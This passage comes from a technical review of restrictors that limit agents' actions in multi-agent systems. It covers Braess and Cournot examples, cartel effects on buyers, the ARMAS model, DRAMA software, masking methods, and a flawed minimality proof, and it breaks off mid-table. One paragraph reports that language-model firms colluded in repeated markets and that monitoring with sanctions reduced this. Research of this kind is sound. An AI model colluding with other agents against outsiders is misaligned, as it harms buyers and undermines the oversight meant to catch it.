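where x₂ is the second agent's share and b is the fixed travel time on the slow road in each agent's own route. The second agent's reward is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

The term −4x₂ is the delay that the second agent's use of the shortcut causes the first. The first agent can't affect this term, so it chooses the share (b − 5)/8, or the nearest share between 0 and 1 if that is out of range. The total reward is highest when each agent's share is (b − 9)/8, with the same limits. For b between 5 and 17, self-interested agents therefore use the shortcut too much.

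At b = 11, the value that corresponds to the original paradox, each agent sends three quarters of its traffic through the shortcut, although the best share would be one quarter. Capping the share at one quarter raises the total reward from 32.5 to 34.5. Total travel time falls from 31.5 to 29.5, or by about 6%. This small gain requires forbidding 75% of the possible shares.

Oesterle and Sharon ran SOAR for values of b from 4 to 18 with ε = 0.001, and its results approximately matched the calculated optimum. For b between 5 and 9, the best outcome is for nobody to use the shortcut. The calculated restriction allows a share of 0 or any share from (b − 5)/4 up. This restriction has the same flaw as the gap in the Cournot market. An agent gets the same reward at 0 as at (b − 5)/4, so both agents may choose the higher share. At b = 9, the higher share sends everything through the shortcut, for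 a total reward of 26, compared with 32 in free play and 34 when neither agent uses it. The forbidden range again has to extend slightly further, past (b − 5)/4.

Rewards are comparable only at the same value of b. Oesterle and Sharon turn travel times into rewards by subtracting them from a constant, and in their general formula this constant rises with b. The total reward can therefore appear to rise as the slow roads get slower.

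### Whose total rises

Oesterle and Sharon write that the Braess and Cournot examples make "a very strong case" for restrictions because every player gains. In the Cournot market, however, the players are the two firms. Buyers take no actions in the game, so their losses do not count.

Economists measure buyers' gain from a market by their surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. With this demand curve, the surplus equals half the square of total output. The table compares free play with two uniform restrictions.

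| | Output per firm | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free play** | 36 | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| **At most 27 each** | 27 | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| **At least 54 each** | 54 | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

Holding the firms at 27 raises their joint profit by 324, but buyers lose 1,134, so the total including buyers falls by 810, or about 16%. The restriction makes the firms behave like a cartel, producing exactly what a monopolist would. Competition had kept output higher, so the firms' "dilemma" was good for everyone else. Optimizing joint profit more successfully makes the overall outcome worse. In the earlier table, as joint profit rises from 2,592 to 2,772, 2,880 and finally 2,916, the total including buyers falls from 5,184 to 4,950, 4,680 and 4,374.

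Competition law treats this type of coordination as harmful. Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between firms, and decisions by associations of firms, that restrict competition, and lists those that "limit or control production" as an example. Exceptions must meet several conditions, including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. An industry association that ran this restrictor would come close to the prohibited case, and buyers here receive no benefit. A rule imposed by a public regulator is not an agreement between firms, but buyers would lose just as much under it.

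Firms that learn may not need a restrictor to reach this outcome. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study firms that play a Cournot game repeatedly, test their beliefs about each other and explore more when their profits are low. They prove that if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, then with suitable learning settings every firm earns more in the long run than in the one-shot equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. The result depends on a particular way of learning, but it casts doubt on the baseline used to measure SOAR's 12.5% gain. If firms would collude anyway, a restrictor that maximizes their profit would raise it only a little, and a regulator acting for buyers would have more collusion to counter.

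Recent work on AI firms aims to prevent collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that cooperation between learning agents can be beneficial but becomes a problem when it harms outsiders. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a system for preventing collusion between language-model firms in repeated Cournot markets with several goods. The system monitors the market and imposes sanctions but does not change the outputs the firms choose. It reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written prohibition in the firms' instructions brought no reliable improvement. Collusion could still count as success for a restrictor whose objective is the firms' joint profit.

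Oesterle and Sharon's formal answer to this objection is that the theorem holds for any objective, not only the sum of the agents' rewards. In the thesis, Oesterle also assumes that the objective already includes considerations such as fairness. The mathematics of this answer is correct. If the objective includes buyers' surplus, the best rule in the Cournot market changes from a cap to a minimum output of 54 per firm, as shown in the last row of the table.

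But this leaves the hardest decisions to whoever chooses the objective. They must first identify everyone the game affects, including people who take no actions in it, and then find a way to measure the effects. Buyers' surplus, for instance, can't be calculated from the firms' profits alone, because it also depends on how much buyers would have paid, which must be estimated. Finally, they must decide how to weigh one group against another. A minimum output of 54 maximizes the total but leaves the firms with no profit, and it works only because the rule also forbids them to shut down.

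Even among the firms, the sum doesn't show how profit is divided. Suppose a uniform rule lets each firm produce either nothing or at least 55. In every pure equilibrium, one firm produces 55 and earns 2,915 while the other produces nothing and earns nothing. SOAR would rate this rule almost as highly as the one that gives each firm 1,458, because the joint profits differ by only 1.

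## What the restrictor sees, what it outputs and how agents receive it

SOAR needs every agent's reward function before it starts, but a learning restrictor has only what it can observe while the agents act. Oesterle's model, the Action-Space Restricted Multi-Agent System (ARMAS), describes what information reaches the restrictor and when. It adds a restrictor to the partially observable stochastic game from the first section.

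Suppose the two flatmates now have three options each evening: cook and clean up, cook and leave the mess, or order a takeaway. One time step runs as follows.

1. The environment is in a state s, such as an empty or a full sink. The restrictor receives s, and each agent i receives its own observation σᵢ(s).
2. The restrictor returns a set of allowed actions ρᵢ(s) for each agent. It might allow everything except leaving the mess.
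3. Each agent chooses one action from its allowed set.
4. The chosen actions determine the agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

Formally, an ARMAS has nine parts, (I, S, O, σ, A, ρ, r, u, δ).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the two flatmates |
| S | the possible states | sink empty, sink full |
| O | the observations each agent can have | what a flatmate can see on coming home |
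| σ | the functions that turn a state into observations | who sees the sink and who doesn't |
| A | the full action sets | clean, leave, takeaway |
| ρ | the functions that turn a state into allowed sets | "no leaving when the sink is full" |
| r | the agents' reward functions | how much each flatmate likes the result |
| u | the restrictor's objective | the sum of both rewards |
| δ | the transition function | how dishes pile up |

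Each agent's policy πᵢ has two inputs, its observation and its allowed set, and must give probability zero to every action outside that set. One step of the whole system is therefore

sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, π(σ(sₜ), ρ(sₜ))).

The definition needs two small corrections. It lets the restrictor return an empty set, but an agent with no actions can't assign probabilities that add up to 1, so every allowed set must contain at least one action. It also makes u depend only on the state. A one-round game has only one state, so u would have the same value whatever the agents did. When Oesterle trains a restrictor, he lets u depend on the actions too, which is necessary for u to measure social welfare.

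### The agents as part of the restrictor's environment

The restrictor's own action is its choice of allowed sets, R. What happens next depends on how the agents choose within R and on how the world responds to their choices. Oesterle combines these two steps into a single transition function:

δ′(s, R) = δ(s, π(σ(s), R)).

Suppose the sink is empty and the mess from one meal is enough to fill it. If two flatmates are unrestricted and each independently leaves a mess with probability 0.8, the sink will be full tomorrow with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If the restrictor forbids leaving a mess, the probability is zero. The restrictor can learn both probabilities by observing the sink, without knowing what the flatmates want. It therefore faces a single-agent reinforcement learning problem, and standard learning methods apply.

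This works best if the agents' habits stay the same. If each flatmate starts leaving the mess with probability 0.3 instead, the probability of a full sink under free choice falls to 0.51, although the restrictor hasn't changed what it does. The state s also leaves out whatever the flatmates have learned, so even a restrictor that observes the full state observes only part of its own environment.

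### Full state or public behaviour

In the general model, the restrictor observes the full state, which may be more than a real restrictor could observe. A traffic authority, for instance, rarely knows every driver's destination. In Oesterle's first learning method, the restrictor observes only public behaviour (the agents' actions and the resulting changes of state), but it also needs the transition function in advance. In one of his traffic examples, the restrictor observes the current travel time on each road.

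The same public behaviour can fit different goals. Oesterle gives an example with two agents, X and Y, who each play 0 or 1. In the first step X plays 1 and Y plays 0, and the system stays in state A. In the second step they swap actions, and the system stays in A again. In the third step both play 0, and the system moves to state B. X may have wanted to stay in A and switched because it expected Y to switch. Or X may have wanted to reach B, seen its first attempt fail and tried the other action. The record fits both explanations, so Oesterle's restrictor predicts actions and doesn't try to infer preferences.

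### The restrictor and the agents' rewards

Oesterle treats the agents as black boxes, but a restrictor that maximizes social welfare still has to know their total reward. The two are compatible because a learning restrictor needs only the sum of the rewards the agents actually received. It doesn't need their reward functions, which give each agent's reward for every possible combination of actions, including those nobody has tried.

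In a simulation, the agents' total reward is easy to get because the environment has already calculated each agent's reward. DRAMA, Oesterle and Grams's software for adding restrictors, uses this total as the restrictor's objective unless the user supplies another. The function that does this has a single line of working code.

Outside a simulation, somebody would have to ask the drivers or firms for their rewards, and they would have reason to exaggerate. Suppose one rule gives two agents 3 each, while another gives the first agent 4 and the second 1. The first rule is better, with a total of 6 against 5. But if the first agent reports 8 under the second rule, the restrictor computes a total of 9 and chooses that rule. Oesterle lists the lack of access to agents' rewards among the problems of reward shaping, but it is equally a problem for a restrictor that maximizes social welfare.

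The user can replace DRAMA's default objective with any function of the environment and the rewards. It could be a quantity that outsiders can measure, such as average travel time. This avoids false reports but counts a minute's delay equally for a tourist and for someone on the way to hospital. The objective could also penalize a list of unacceptable states. Oesterle's first learning method uses an objective of −1 when a window is open while the heating is on, and 0 otherwise. With this objective the agents really are black boxes, but the restrictor no longer optimizes their total reward.

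### How many restrictions there are to choose from

An agent with k actions has 2ᵏ − 1 possible allowed sets, because each action is either allowed or forbidden and at least one must be allowed. Ten actions give 1,023 sets. A restrictor that applies the same set to every agent has only these 1,023 options however many agents there are, but choosing separately for three agents gives 1,023³, or about 1.07 billion, combinations.

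Oesterle gives a far larger number for separate restrictions, which would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in this case. It counts every set of joint actions, including those defined by rules such as "these two agents may not both take the motorway". ARMAS can't express such a rule because it restricts each agent independently.

The number of options grows further if the restriction depends on the state. With ten actions and 100 states, there are about 10³⁰¹ uniform restriction policies. A learner doesn't have to list them, because a neural network can give one yes-or-no output per action, which takes ten outputs instead of 1,023. Oesterle also mentions a technique by Majeed and Hutter that makes such decisions one after another, which makes the sequence of steps longer.

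A restrictor that decides separately whether to allow each action can end up forbidding all of them. When DRAMA samples a random restriction for a list of actions, it allows each one with probability one half, so with three actions, one sample in eight allows none. The designer has to prevent this. Oesterle's first method includes a "do nothing" action that the restrictor can't remove, and his traffic example always keeps at least one route open.

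Oesterle calls a restriction conditional if the same rule applies to every agent but its result depends on what the agent observes. This falls between a uniform restriction and a separate one for each agent. For example, the restrictor might forbid left turns at one junction and allow them elsewhere. Agents with the same observation at the same time always get the same set of allowed actions, so the restrictor may update its policy only after it has served every agent in that step. Oesterle considers this fair because an agent's identity plays no role, but a conditional rule can still single out any agent if observations include something unique to each one, such as a home address.

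For an agent with the allowed set Rᵢ, the formula behind the degrees of restriction in the previous section is

degree of restriction = 1 − |Rᵢ| / |Aᵢ|,

where |·| is the number of actions or, for continuous actions, the total length of the intervals. The figure for the whole system is the average over all agents, which can hide large differences. Three agents who each lose three of ten actions average 0.3, and so do three agents of whom one has a single action left and the others are free.

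The degree of restriction also depends on which actions count as the full action set. If a driver at a junction can take only two of a network's ten roads, closing one of those two gives a degree of 0.1 when all ten roads count and 0.5 when only the two feasible ones do. Oesterle recommends counting only the feasible actions in such cases.

### Acting at every step or watching first

The restrictor applies its policy at every step, but it doesn't have to change the policy that often. Oesterle considers it plausible that the restrictor should first observe the current policy's effect for enough steps, since agents need time to adjust to a new rule. Waiting limits how many rules it can test. If agents take 1,000 steps to adjust, a run of 100,000 steps can test only 100 rules, less than a tenth of the 1,023 non-empty sets that can be formed from ten actions.

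In one of Oesterle's demonstrations, based on the Cournot market, the restrictor allows every action until the firms' outputs settle, then estimates the market's parameters from those outputs and imposes a single restriction. In the earlier example, it would infer from outputs of 36 each that the market size is 108, which is all it needs to calculate the best cap. It doesn't need to observe the firms' profits, but only because its designer has already specified that the game is a Cournot market, which gives it the form of their reward functions.

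### How DRAMA runs the cycle

DRAMA extends PettingZoo, a toolkit in which agents act in turns. Before each agent's turn, the software gets a restriction from the restrictor and adds it to that agent's observation. DRAMA's *Framework* page describes the restrictor as a regular agent whose actions are restrictions, so a user can train it with the same kinds of algorithm as the other agents.

DRAMA differs slightly from ARMAS, where all allowed sets depend on the same state. In a turn-based game, DRAMA's restrictor can observe the first agent's move before choosing which actions to allow the second. The restriction is uniform only if the restrictor returns the same set at every turn in the round.

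DRAMA can store a restriction in several forms.

| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set | the allowed actions | roads 2 and 5 |
| Vector | yes or no for every action | no, yes, no, no, yes |
| Union of intervals | the allowed ranges | outputs from 0 to 27 and from 55 to 108 |
| Buckets | yes or no for ranges of equal width | outputs from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on |
| Predicate | a condition that an action must meet | all points inside a circle |

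A set uses less memory than a vector when only a few of many actions are allowed. Oesterle cites the video game Dota 2, where a vector would need 1,837,080 entries, one for each action, with every observation. Buckets are simple to learn with but coarse. If they are one unit wide, for example, a restriction can't start or end at 26.5. Predicates can describe any shape, but DRAMA can't convert them to the fixed-length lists that most learning algorithms need, and its class for a restrictor that outputs predicates is an empty placeholder.

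DRAMA's interval sampling is also biased, which could affect a restrictor that explores at random. DRAMA picks the start of each forbidden interval uniformly, then picks its end between that point and the top of the range. It repeats this four times on average. By my calculation, this forbids a value a tenth of the way up the range about 30% of the time, and a value nine tenths of the way up about 54% of the time. A restrictor exploring at random would therefore test low caps more often than low minimums.

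By default, DRAMA stops with an error if an agent chooses a forbidden action. But the code skips this check for an action numbered 0, usually the first in a list, so an agent that ignores its restriction could still take that action. The formal model, however, assumes that agents cannot break restrictions.

### Masking and replacement

Most learning algorithms assume a fixed list of actions. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) explains that changing lists only complicate the notation in the classical theory, but are an obstacle on graphics processors, which get their speed by applying one operation to the whole table of states and actions at once. The usual solution is to keep the full table and mark the invalid entries.

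Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) gives an example with four actions. The agent's neural network gives each action a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. To forbid the third action, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. A Q-learning agent can choose the allowed action with the highest estimated value, provided that it also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state.

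In Grams's example, the agent's score for a masked action doesn't change during learning, so the agent may return to its old behaviour as soon as a restrictor lifts the ban. In a large network, though, the score can drift as the agent learns other things.

An agent that can face different restrictions in the same situation also needs an input that identifies the current one. *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, makes the mask part of the state, so the same position with two different sets of allowed moves counts as two states. ARMAS similarly gives the agent's policy the allowed set as a second input. *VAM* also shows that a mask is the limiting case of a penalty, since the best policy gives a forbidden action probability zero as the penalty for it grows without bound.

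Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps a forbidden action for either a random allowed action or the nearest allowed one, a method called projection. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) similarly distinguishes masking from "shielding", which corrects an action only when it breaks a rule. It uses masking because its many constraints would otherwise lead to futile actions and longer training.

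Replacing an agent's action makes it less clear which action the agent should learn from. In the Cournot market with a gap from 27 to 55, a firm whose rival produces 27 chooses to produce 40.5, and projection changes this to 27. If the firm records 40.5, it credits that output with the profit from producing 27. If it records 27, it learns from an action it didn't choose. Grams notes that this violates an assumption of algorithms that learn only from their own policy.

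Restrictors also use masks for an unusual purpose. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) finds that most masks remove irrelevant or unsafe actions, so the agent loses little of value, but a restrictor often has to remove the action that the agent would choose. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) is closer to a restrictor in that an AI system limits people's options. But it does so to improve the decisions of the person it limits, who may choose badly from a longer list, whereas a restrictor can help the group even when every agent chooses well.

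### Continuous actions split into intervals

Continuous actions are harder to mask because a restriction can split the allowed actions into several intervals. Grams studied this with a simulated agent that crosses a map by choosing a direction between −110 and 110 degrees at each step. Obstacles block some directions, so the number of allowed intervals varies.

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so the designer has to set a maximum number of intervals in advance, and unused inputs are filled with zeros. If the maximum is three, the single interval from 2 to 8 becomes (2, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a set of four intervals doesn't fit.

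Grams proposed two ways around this limit. Parameterized action masking (PAM) divides the range into nine bins, and the agent chooses a bin and an exact direction within it. The mask removes a whole bin if any part of it is forbidden, so one forbidden degree can remove more than 24 degrees from the agent's options. MPS-TD3 runs the network once for each allowed interval to get the best direction in that interval, and a second network estimates which of these directions is best overall.

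The table shows how agents trained with moving obstacles performed on new maps with several obstacles, in 240 test runs per method.

| How the agent handles forbidden directions | Reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision, no restriction | 33.8% | 22.9 |
| Random replacement | 95.4% | 21.4 |
| Projection to the nearest allowed direction | 95.0% | 19.8 |
| Masking with nine fixed directions | 96.3% | 17.9 |
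| Masking with the intervals joined into one | 99.2% | 17.6 |
| MPS-TD3 | 99.2% | 21.1 |
| PAM | 0% | – |

PAM failed because its value estimates kept growing until training became unstable. MPS-TD3 reached the goal as often as the best alternative but took longer routes. PAM and masking with fixed directions used different learning algorithms from the other methods, so the comparison isn't exact. The task was also fairly easy, with an average of only 1.3 to 1.4 separate intervals at a time. *Excluding the Irrelevant* has since extended continuous masking from simple ranges to more general shapes. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* presents its software as extending masking to continuous actions, but the extension covers how to represent a restriction and pass it on, not how an agent can learn to act well under one, which Oesterle considers an open problem.

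The results were quite different when Grams trained the agents without obstacles and added obstacles only in the tests. With several obstacles, only masking with nine fixed directions still worked well, probably because these agents had already estimated the value of all nine directions and could use their second choice when the mask removed the first.

If a restrictor observes agents before restricting them, they learn with all their actions and then suddenly lose some. If total reward falls after a new restriction, the rule may be bad, or the agents may not yet know how to act under it. The restrictor can't tell which from total reward alone, so it could discard a good rule if it judges too early.

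## Learning by counting actions and removing the costliest

*Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Pernpeintner, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt, 2021) introduced the first learned restrictor, which is meant to keep a system out of states that the designer has marked as bad. It counts how often each agent takes each action in each state, uses these frequencies to predict what the agents will do, and forbids the actions that appear riskiest. A restrictor that judges rules by total reward has to wait while the agents adjust to each rule, but this one doesn't because it doesn't measure reward. Its tests can therefore show whether a restrictor can learn to prevent bad states, but not whether its restrictions raise total reward.

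### A house with three agents

Oesterle explains the method with a smart home described by seven on/off variables: time of day, occupancy, window, blinds, heating, lights and alarm. Three agents share control of the house. At each step, each agent may switch one of the last five variables or do nothing, which gives it six actions. If several agents switch the same variable, it changes only once. The designer wants three rules to hold:

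- the heating is off when the window is open
- the alarm is on when the house is empty
- the lights are off when the house is empty

A state that breaks a rule costs 1, and any other state costs 0. The restrictor knows in advance which state each combination of actions leads to, so it only has to learn what the agents will do. It keeps one counter for each combination of agent, state and action. With 3 agents, 128 states and 6 actions, that makes 2,304 counters.

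1. Turn the counts for the current state into a probability for each agent's actions. In a state it has never seen, every action gets 1/6.
2. Multiply the three agents' probabilities to get a forecast for each of the 216 joint actions, then multiply each forecast by the cost of the state that would follow.
3. Add up the results for all joint actions that are still allowed. If the sum is no higher than a threshold α, stop.
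4. Otherwise, work out how much of the sum involves each remaining action of each agent. Forbid the action with the largest share, but never "do nothing", and return to step 3.

The sum in step 3 is the expected cost

Σ c(δ(s, a)) × P₁(a₁) × P₂(a₂) × P₃(a₃),

where c is the cost of a state, δ(s, a) is the state that follows joint action a, and Pᵢ is the forecast for agent i. The cost of 1 for a bad state comes from the extended abstract by Pernpeintner. The thesis uses an objective of −1 instead and puts it into the algorithm unchanged. Taken literally, this makes the sum negative, and the restrictor never forbids anything.

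Oesterle follows the house through five steps. It is twice in the same bad state, with the window open and the heating on during the day, somebody at home and everything else off. The agents took the following actions on those two occasions.

| | Blinds | Window | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the house returns to this state, it stays bad unless somebody closes the window or turns off the heating. According to the counts, only agent 2 might do so, with probability 0.5, so the expected cost is 0.5. This is above the threshold of about 0.007 that Oesterle uses for three agents, so the restrictor has to forbid at least one action.

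Two actions tie for the largest share of the cost, at 0.5 each: agent 2 switching the lights and agent 1 moving the blinds. The algorithm has no rule for choosing between them. Forbidding agent 2 to switch the lights is sensible, because the forecast then has agent 2 closing the window. Moving the blinds has nothing to do with the problem and ties only because agent 1 always does it in this state, so every bad outcome in the forecast includes it. Forbidding it would also bring the sum to zero, since agent 1 has never done anything else here, and the restrictor would stop. Agent 2 would still be as likely to switch the lights as to close the window.

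### The two experiments

Oesterle tested the method only on the heating rule, with two, three and five agents that followed fixed, random policies. In the deterministic experiment, an agent always took the same action in a given state, while in the stochastic one it chose according to fixed probabilities. The results are averages over ten runs of about 100 steps, each starting in a random state. The threshold was 1.5/6ⁿ for n agents, or about 0.042, 0.007 and 0.0002. In an unfamiliar state, this threshold allows exactly one bad joint action, so the restrictor can always meet it by leaving only "do nothing".

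Without restrictions, the house was in a bad state about 25% of the time, as expected when one in four combinations of window and heating is bad. The restrictor reduced this share substantially in both experiments and for every number of agents. Oesterle shows the reductions as curves, without final percentages. The degree of restriction also fell over time, which Oesterle takes as a sign that the restrictor was learning. The thesis's degrees of restriction are not comparable with those in the extended abstract, which counts joint actions. If three agents each lose one of six actions, the degree is 17% by the thesis's measure and 42% by the abstract's.

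The degree of restriction probably falls because the restrictor learns, but learning may contribute much less to preventing bad states. Most of the house's states can occur only a few times in about 100 steps, so the restrictor often relies on the uniform forecast. This forecast is enough to prevent a bad state. With three agents, an open window and the heating off, it leads the restrictor to forbid all three from touching the heating. The counts later let the restrictor lift the ban for agents that never use the heating in that state.

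A fixed rule could prevent bad states without any counting. While the window is open, nobody may touch the heating, and while it is closed, nobody may open it. Once the house is in a good state, this rule keeps it from ever becoming bad. Oesterle argues that fixed rules either take away too much autonomy or fail against unforeseen strategies, but this one takes only one action in six from each agent and works whatever the agents do. The experiments compare the restrictor only with having no restrictions, so they don't show whether learning has any advantage over such a rule.

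The restrictor also became less effective as the number of agents grew. Oesterle suggests that probability is then spread over more joint actions, which leaves fewer that are clearly dangerous. Ties like the one between the blinds and the lights may be another cause. After one visit to a state, the restrictor predicts that deterministic agents will repeat exactly what they did. If the result was bad, it assigns the full cost to every agent's action. If five agents each switched something and only one turned on the heating, a random choice among the five tied actions picks the heating 20% of the time.

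### What the forecasts assume

A ban helps only if the agent does something better instead. Oesterle assumes that forbidding one action leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose an agent turns on the heating 50% of the time, moves the blinds 30% and switches the lights 20%. Under this assumption, if the heating is forbidden, the agent will move the blinds 60% of the time and switch the lights 40%. But if the agent wants to be warm, it may close the window instead, even if it has never done so before.

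This assumption is especially weak for self-interested agents, because restrictions are meant to change their behaviour. In the Braess table, both agents always play b, so the counts don't show how they would choose between a and c. The whole gain from banning b comes from actions that neither agent has taken yet, so this method cannot predict it. The deterministic experiment has a similar problem, because an agent with one fixed action per state has no defined behaviour when the restrictor forbids that action.

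Multiplying the agents' probabilities assumes that they act independently within a step. Suppose the window is closed and the heating is off. One agent opens the window half the time, and another turns on the heating half the time. The forecast risk of both happening in the same step is 0.25. If the agents take turns, the true risk is zero, and if they always act together, it is 0.5. The counts are the same in each case. Agents that remember the previous step could easily develop either pattern.

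The method also assumes that agents will keep behaving as they have, and Oesterle acknowledges that changes in behaviour can make its forecasts less accurate. The counters never discard old observations, so if an agent turned on the heating on its first 50 visits to a state and then stopped, after 50 more visits the forecast probability of heating would still be 50%. This is a serious weakness if the agents are also learning, because the restrictor's environment is then non-stationary.

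The restrictor's bans also distort the counts, because it can't observe an agent taking a forbidden action. Suppose it sees one of three agents turn on the heating on the first visit to a state and then forbids this, and nothing else in that state is risky. The forecast for turning on the heating falls with every visit, to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 143 more visits it reaches 1/144, which is exactly the threshold, and the restrictor lifts the ban, even though the agent may be as likely as before to turn on the heating when allowed.

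Neither experiment properly tests these assumptions, because the agents' policies were fixed and independent. Yet Pernpeintner justifies the method by arguing that agents may act strategically or try to mislead each other.

### Does the method forbid more than it has to?

Pernpeintner and colleagues claim in their main theorem that the expected cost of the next step ends up within the threshold and that the restriction is Pareto-minimal, meaning the restrictor could not allow any more actions and still meet the threshold. The thesis includes a proof, which the extended abstract omits, but both claims are false for the algorithm as written.

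A counterexample to minimality has two agents and a threshold of 0.05. Agent 1 plays a harmless action a with probability 0.8 and four other harmless actions with probability 0.05 each. Agent 2 plays b₁ and b₂ with probability 0.4 each, and both lead to a bad state whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 plays a safe action, "do nothing", with probability 0.2. "Do nothing" is also one of agent 1's four less frequent actions, so the theorem's condition on that action holds.

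| Action forbidden | Its cost at that point | Expected cost left |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.80 |
| a | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| b₁ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| b₂ | 0.08 | 0 |

The restrictor forbids a first because agent 1 plays it so often that most bad outcomes occur alongside it. At that point a has a cost of 0.64, while b₁ and b₂ have 0.40 each. But forbidding only b₁ and b₂ would bring the expected cost to zero, so the ban on a is unnecessary.

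Oesterle's proof mistakenly compares costs from different points in the process. Oesterle argues that an action forbidden earlier had at least as high a cost as the last one forbidden, so restoring it must push the total back above the threshold. But action a had a cost of 0.64 only while agent 2 could still play b₁ and b₂. Once the restrictor has forbidden both, restoring a adds nothing to the total, whereas restoring b₂ would add 0.08.

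The same thing can happen in the smart home. Suppose three agents are in a state the restrictor has never seen, with the window closed and the heating off. The house becomes bad only if one agent opens the window and another turns on the heating, so forbidding all three to open the window is enough. The restrictor instead forbids one agent to open the window and then forbids the same agent to turn on the heating, because that action now has the highest cost. It needs two more bans to reach the threshold. Depending on how it breaks ties, it can use them to forbid the other two agents to open the window, which makes the heating ban unnecessary.

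A final check would make the theorem's minimality claim true. After the last ban, the restrictor would go through the forbidden actions one at a time and restore each one if doing so keeps the sum within the threshold. One pass is enough, because restoring an action never lowers the sum. In the example, the check would restore a and keep the bans on b₁ and b₂.

The other fault is more serious because it affects safety. After the restrictor forbids a, agent 1 must still act, and under Oesterle's assumption about relative odds, the probability of each of its four remaining actions rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Agent 2 behaves as before, so the true risk of a bad state is still 0.8. The algorithm keeps the old probabilities and calculates a risk of 0.16. With a threshold of 0.2, it would stop after forbidding only a harmless action. Oesterle describes the threshold as an upper bound on the probability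 of a bad state, but here the true risk is four times the threshold.

To correct this, the restrictor could divide the sum by the total probability of the remaining joint actions, which gives 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. It could then choose the ban that lowers this corrected risk most. Forbidding a would not change the risk, while forbidding b₁ would lower it to about 0.67, so the restrictor would forbid b₁ and then b₂. However, the corrected risk can rise when the restrictor forbids a safe action, so this version would need a new proof.

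### Why it handles only a few agents

With n agents and k actions each, the restrictor forbids at most n(k − 1) actions per step. Before each ban, it calculates the cost of up to nk actions, using a table with kⁿ joint actions. The running time per step therefore grows in the worst case as

n² × kⁿ⁺².

The table shows what this means for agents with six actions.

| Agents | Joint actions | Worst-case operations per step |
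|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | about 70,000 |
| 5 | 7,776 | about 7 million |
| 10 | about 60 million | about 218 billion |

The restrictor repeats this calculation at every step. Memory for the counters grows in proportion to the number of agents but doubles with each additional on/off variable. A house with 30 such variables would need about 19 billion counters for three agents, even if each agent still had only six actions.

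For simple rules, the restrictor doesn't need the table of joint actions. Suppose the window is open and the heating is off. The next state is bad if nobody touches the window and somebody turns on the heating, which has the probability

Π(1 − wᵢ) − Π(1 − wᵢ − hᵢ),

where wᵢ and hᵢ are the forecasts that agent i will switch the window or the heating, and Π means multiplying over all agents. This takes only a few operations per agent, so a hundred agents would be no problem. The exponential running time comes from a method that has to work for any set of bad states. Oesterle suggests looking for a more compact way to represent the restrictor's knowledge.

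Each counter is tied to one agent, so the restrictor has no data on an agent that has just joined, even if the new agent behaves exactly like the others. Faster arithmetic would not solve this problem. Pernpeintner lists it among the method's drawbacks on a 2021 poster and reports having already moved to reinforcement learning.

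## Training the restrictor by reinforcement learning

A restrictor trained by reinforcement learning learns from the reward that follows each restriction, so it needs no counters, no forecasts of each agent's actions and no advance knowledge of how the world responds. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues trained a restrictor this way alongside agents that were also learning. The restrictor helped most in the harder versions of their task, but the experiment doesn't show why it helped, and the agents had no conflict of interest.

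### How the algorithm adjusts a set of allowed actions

Oesterle and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with its usual settings for both the restrictor and the agents.

Before an agent acts, the restrictor's neural network receives the full state and that agent's observation. In the usual design for such choices, the network gives each of the agent's actions a probability of being allowed, then draws "allow" or "forbid" accordingly. An untrained network allows each action about half of the time, so the degree of restriction starts near 50%.

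After a batch of steps, PPO compares the rewards that followed each choice with what a second network had predicted. The difference is the advantage, A. If A is positive, PPO makes the chosen set more likely in that situation, and if A is negative, less likely. For each choice, it tries to raise

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where q is the new probability of the chosen set divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the restrictor allowed only actions 2 and 5, a choice that had a probability of 0.10, and the result was better than predicted. With ε = 0.2, the formula favours raising this probability to 0.12 but gives no credit for going further. This prevents one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

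The restrictor chooses a separate set of allowed actions for each agent but gets only one reward per step. With 20 agents, a high reward makes all 20 sets more likely to be chosen again, including any that contributed nothing, so the restrictor needs many steps to learn which choices mattered.

### The dining diplomats

Oesterle and colleagues tested the restrictor on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem, named after a classic computer science puzzle about philosophers sharing a table. The agents sit in a circle, and each plays one card per step. They should all play the same card, but each agent sees only its own last card and those of its two neighbours, while the restrictor sees every card on the table.

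The experiment uses two rewards. An agent's local reward is 1 if its card matches both neighbours' cards, and 0 otherwise. The global reward is 1 if all cards on the table match, and 0 otherwise.

The game came in four sizes. The last two columns show how likely each reward is if every agent picks its card at random.

| Size | Agents | Cards | Possible states | Chance of a local reward, per agent | Chance of the global reward |
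|---|---|---|---|---|---|
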